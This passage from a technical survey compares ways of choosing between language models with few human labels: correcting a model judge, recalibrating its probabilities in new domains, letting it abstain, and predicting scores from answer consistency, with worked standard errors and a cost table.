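Human grades can correct the judge. Suppose people grade 200 texts from each candidate, and the user subtracts the share that the judge wrongly passed. If the errors are independent and the judge has graded very many texts, the corrected gap has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the user picks the right candidate about 97% of the time. With the same 400 human grades and no judge, the standard error is 4.7 points, and the user picks the right candidate about 80% of the time.

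This large gain depends on a judge that is right on 98.5% of the first candidate's texts and 91.5% of the second's. Hsu and colleagues report a result by Dorner and co-authors that when a judge is only about as accurate as the model it grades, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels by more than half. A clearly better judge may not exist for the strongest candidates.

### Recalibrating a judge in a new domain

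A judge can also give a probability that an answer is correct. If these probabilities are calibrated on the target, their average estimates a candidate's accuracy. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether a correction learned in one domain works in another, using 13 judges and 1,176 transfers between eight domains, including mathematics, summarization and code.

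They compared two corrections. Temperature scaling here divides the log-odds of the judge's probability by a constant, so a constant of 2 turns 0.90 into 0.75. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another. The table covers the 448 main transfers, where the uncorrected probabilities had an average squared error of 0.414.

| Correction | Labels used | Change in squared error | Transfers made worse |
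|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 24 source | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt | 24 source | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt with importance weights | 24 source | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature | 16 target | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt | 16 target | −0.136 | 12% |

Afrin and Shihab emphasise the contrast between 9% and 34%, but the two figures come from different corrections as well as different labels. Even with source labels, temperature scaling did harm in only 13% of transfers. Target labels mattered much more for Platt scaling, probably because its added constant partly reflects how often answers were correct in the source domain.

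Importance weighting made no difference. A classifier separated source from target questions almost perfectly, so the two sets barely overlapped. After capping, the weights were nearly equal, with an effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24. This high value was misleading, as in the earlier examples of missing support.

They also tested a statistical check meant to detect when a correction fails on the target. It raised no false alarms, but it detected only 13% of failures even with 1,024 target labels. Fitting a new correction with 16 target labels was therefore more useful than checking an old one with 1,024.

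The study had only 40 questions per domain, answers from two small models, and one frontier judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fitting Platt scaling on source labels made this judge's probabilities worse on average, but fitting it on 16 target labels improved them in all 56 transfers.

Better overall calibration does not guarantee a better choice of model. In the example with the reversed order, 98% of the first candidate's texts that the judge passes are good, but only 89% of the second's. If the judge gives all these texts the same probability, a single correction for both candidates cannot account for this difference. The user would need to fit a separate correction for each candidate, which requires labels for each.

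### Letting the judge abstain

Another approach is to use only the judge's confident verdicts. In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), a judge compares two texts and abstains if its confidence is below a threshold. Pairs on which a cheap judge abstains go to a stronger one.

The method measures the judge's confidence by prompting it up to five times, each time with a few example preferences from a different person, and averaging the resulting probabilities. This simulates a panel of annotators, and confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

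The method sets the threshold by starting at a very high value and lowering it step by step. At each value, it compares the judge with human preferences and computes an upper confidence limit on the judge's disagreement rate. It stops before this limit exceeds the rate the user will accept. For example, if the judge disagrees with people on 30 of 300 pairs, the 90% upper limit is about 13%, which is low enough for a user who accepts 15%.

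The method guarantees, with 90% probability over the choice of labelled pairs, that the judge agrees with people at the required rate on the pairs it does not skip. On real chatbot conversations, with 500 labelled pairs and a target of 85%, the method met the target in 91% of runs and judged 63% of pairs. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of pairs when it judged every pair. Compared with asking GPT-4 once about every pair, the method cost 2.8 times as much with five simulated annotators and about a third less with one.

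The guarantee assumes that the labelled pairs are random draws from the same distribution as the pairs to be judged, so after a shift the user needs a few hundred human preferences from the target distribution. Jung and colleagues tested one kind of shift, setting the threshold on conversations with some models and testing it on conversations with others. The method still met its targets in more than 90% of runs. But the prompts came from the same collection, so the result is better evidence for using the threshold with new candidate models than with new kinds of prompt.

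The guarantee also applies to the average over all judged pairs, not to each candidate. A judge with 85% agreement could give a candidate a 40% win rate even though people prefer that candidate in 55% of pairs, if every error went against it. Abstention can also bias the win rate, because a candidate may do better on the skipped pairs than on the others. People agreed with one another less often on the skipped pairs, so these tend to be more subjective.

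### Predicting a score and its uncertainty

Hsu and colleagues use a few scored texts to learn what a model's consistency implies about its quality. Their benchmark covers 11 datasets of long outputs such as summaries, code and explanations. The best method has three steps:

1. Have the model answer each prompt three times and measure how similar the answers are.
2. On prompts with known scores, fit a regression that predicts the score from this similarity.
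3. For a new prompt, predict the score and an interval that should contain it 95% of the time.

This method works with scores between 0 and 1, whereas thresholded confidence requires answers to be right or wrong. Its root-mean-square error averaged 0.14 with all the training data and 0.17 with only 16 scored examples, compared with 0.22 for a model judge that saw 16 examples in its prompt.

The intervals were less reliable. Those based on the similarity measure contained the true score about 79% of the time instead of 95%. The judge's own intervals contained it less than half the time.

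A small typical error can also be misleading. For some measures of summary quality, nearly all the texts had similar scores, so predicting the average for every text gave a small error.

To choose between models, a user would fit one regression per candidate and average its predictions over the target prompts. If 16 scores set the overall level of each regression and the typical error is 0.17, the estimated gap between two candidates has a standard error of about 0.06. This is too large to separate candidates that differ by a few hundredths, and adding unlabelled prompts would not change that. Hsu and colleagues did not rank models, and their training and test examples came from the same datasets, so their results don't show how the regressions behave after a shift.

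### What each route costs

The routes differ in what the user pays for and in what the user must still take on trust.

| Route | Main cost | Assumption it replaces | What must still hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random target labels | The most labels for a given reliability, in most tests | Any assumption about the shift | The labels are right and later prompts are similar |
| CODA | Often 25 to 100 labels, and every candidate's predictions on the pool | Any assumption about the shift | As above, and the classes are not too unequal |
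| Select-LLM | Reference answers for chosen prompts, and every candidate's text for the whole pool | Any assumption about the shift | As for random labels, and similarity to a reference reflects quality |
| Model judge alone | One judgement per text or pair | The need for a human scorer | The judge's errors affect all candidates about equally |
| Judge that abstains | About 400 to 500 human preferences | Trust in the judge's own confidence | The labelled pairs resemble the target, and neither errors nor abstentions favour one candidate |
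| Predicted scores | About 16 scored texts per candidate, and three answers per prompt | That confidence and quality are on the same scale | The link between consistency and quality is the same on the target |

With language models, generating text adds to the cost of labelling. For 20 candidate models and a pool of 1,000 prompts, Select-LLM needs 20,000 generated texts before the first label. Labelling 100 random prompts requires only 2,000, so random labelling can cost less overall when generation is expensive and reference answers are cheap, even if it uses more labels.
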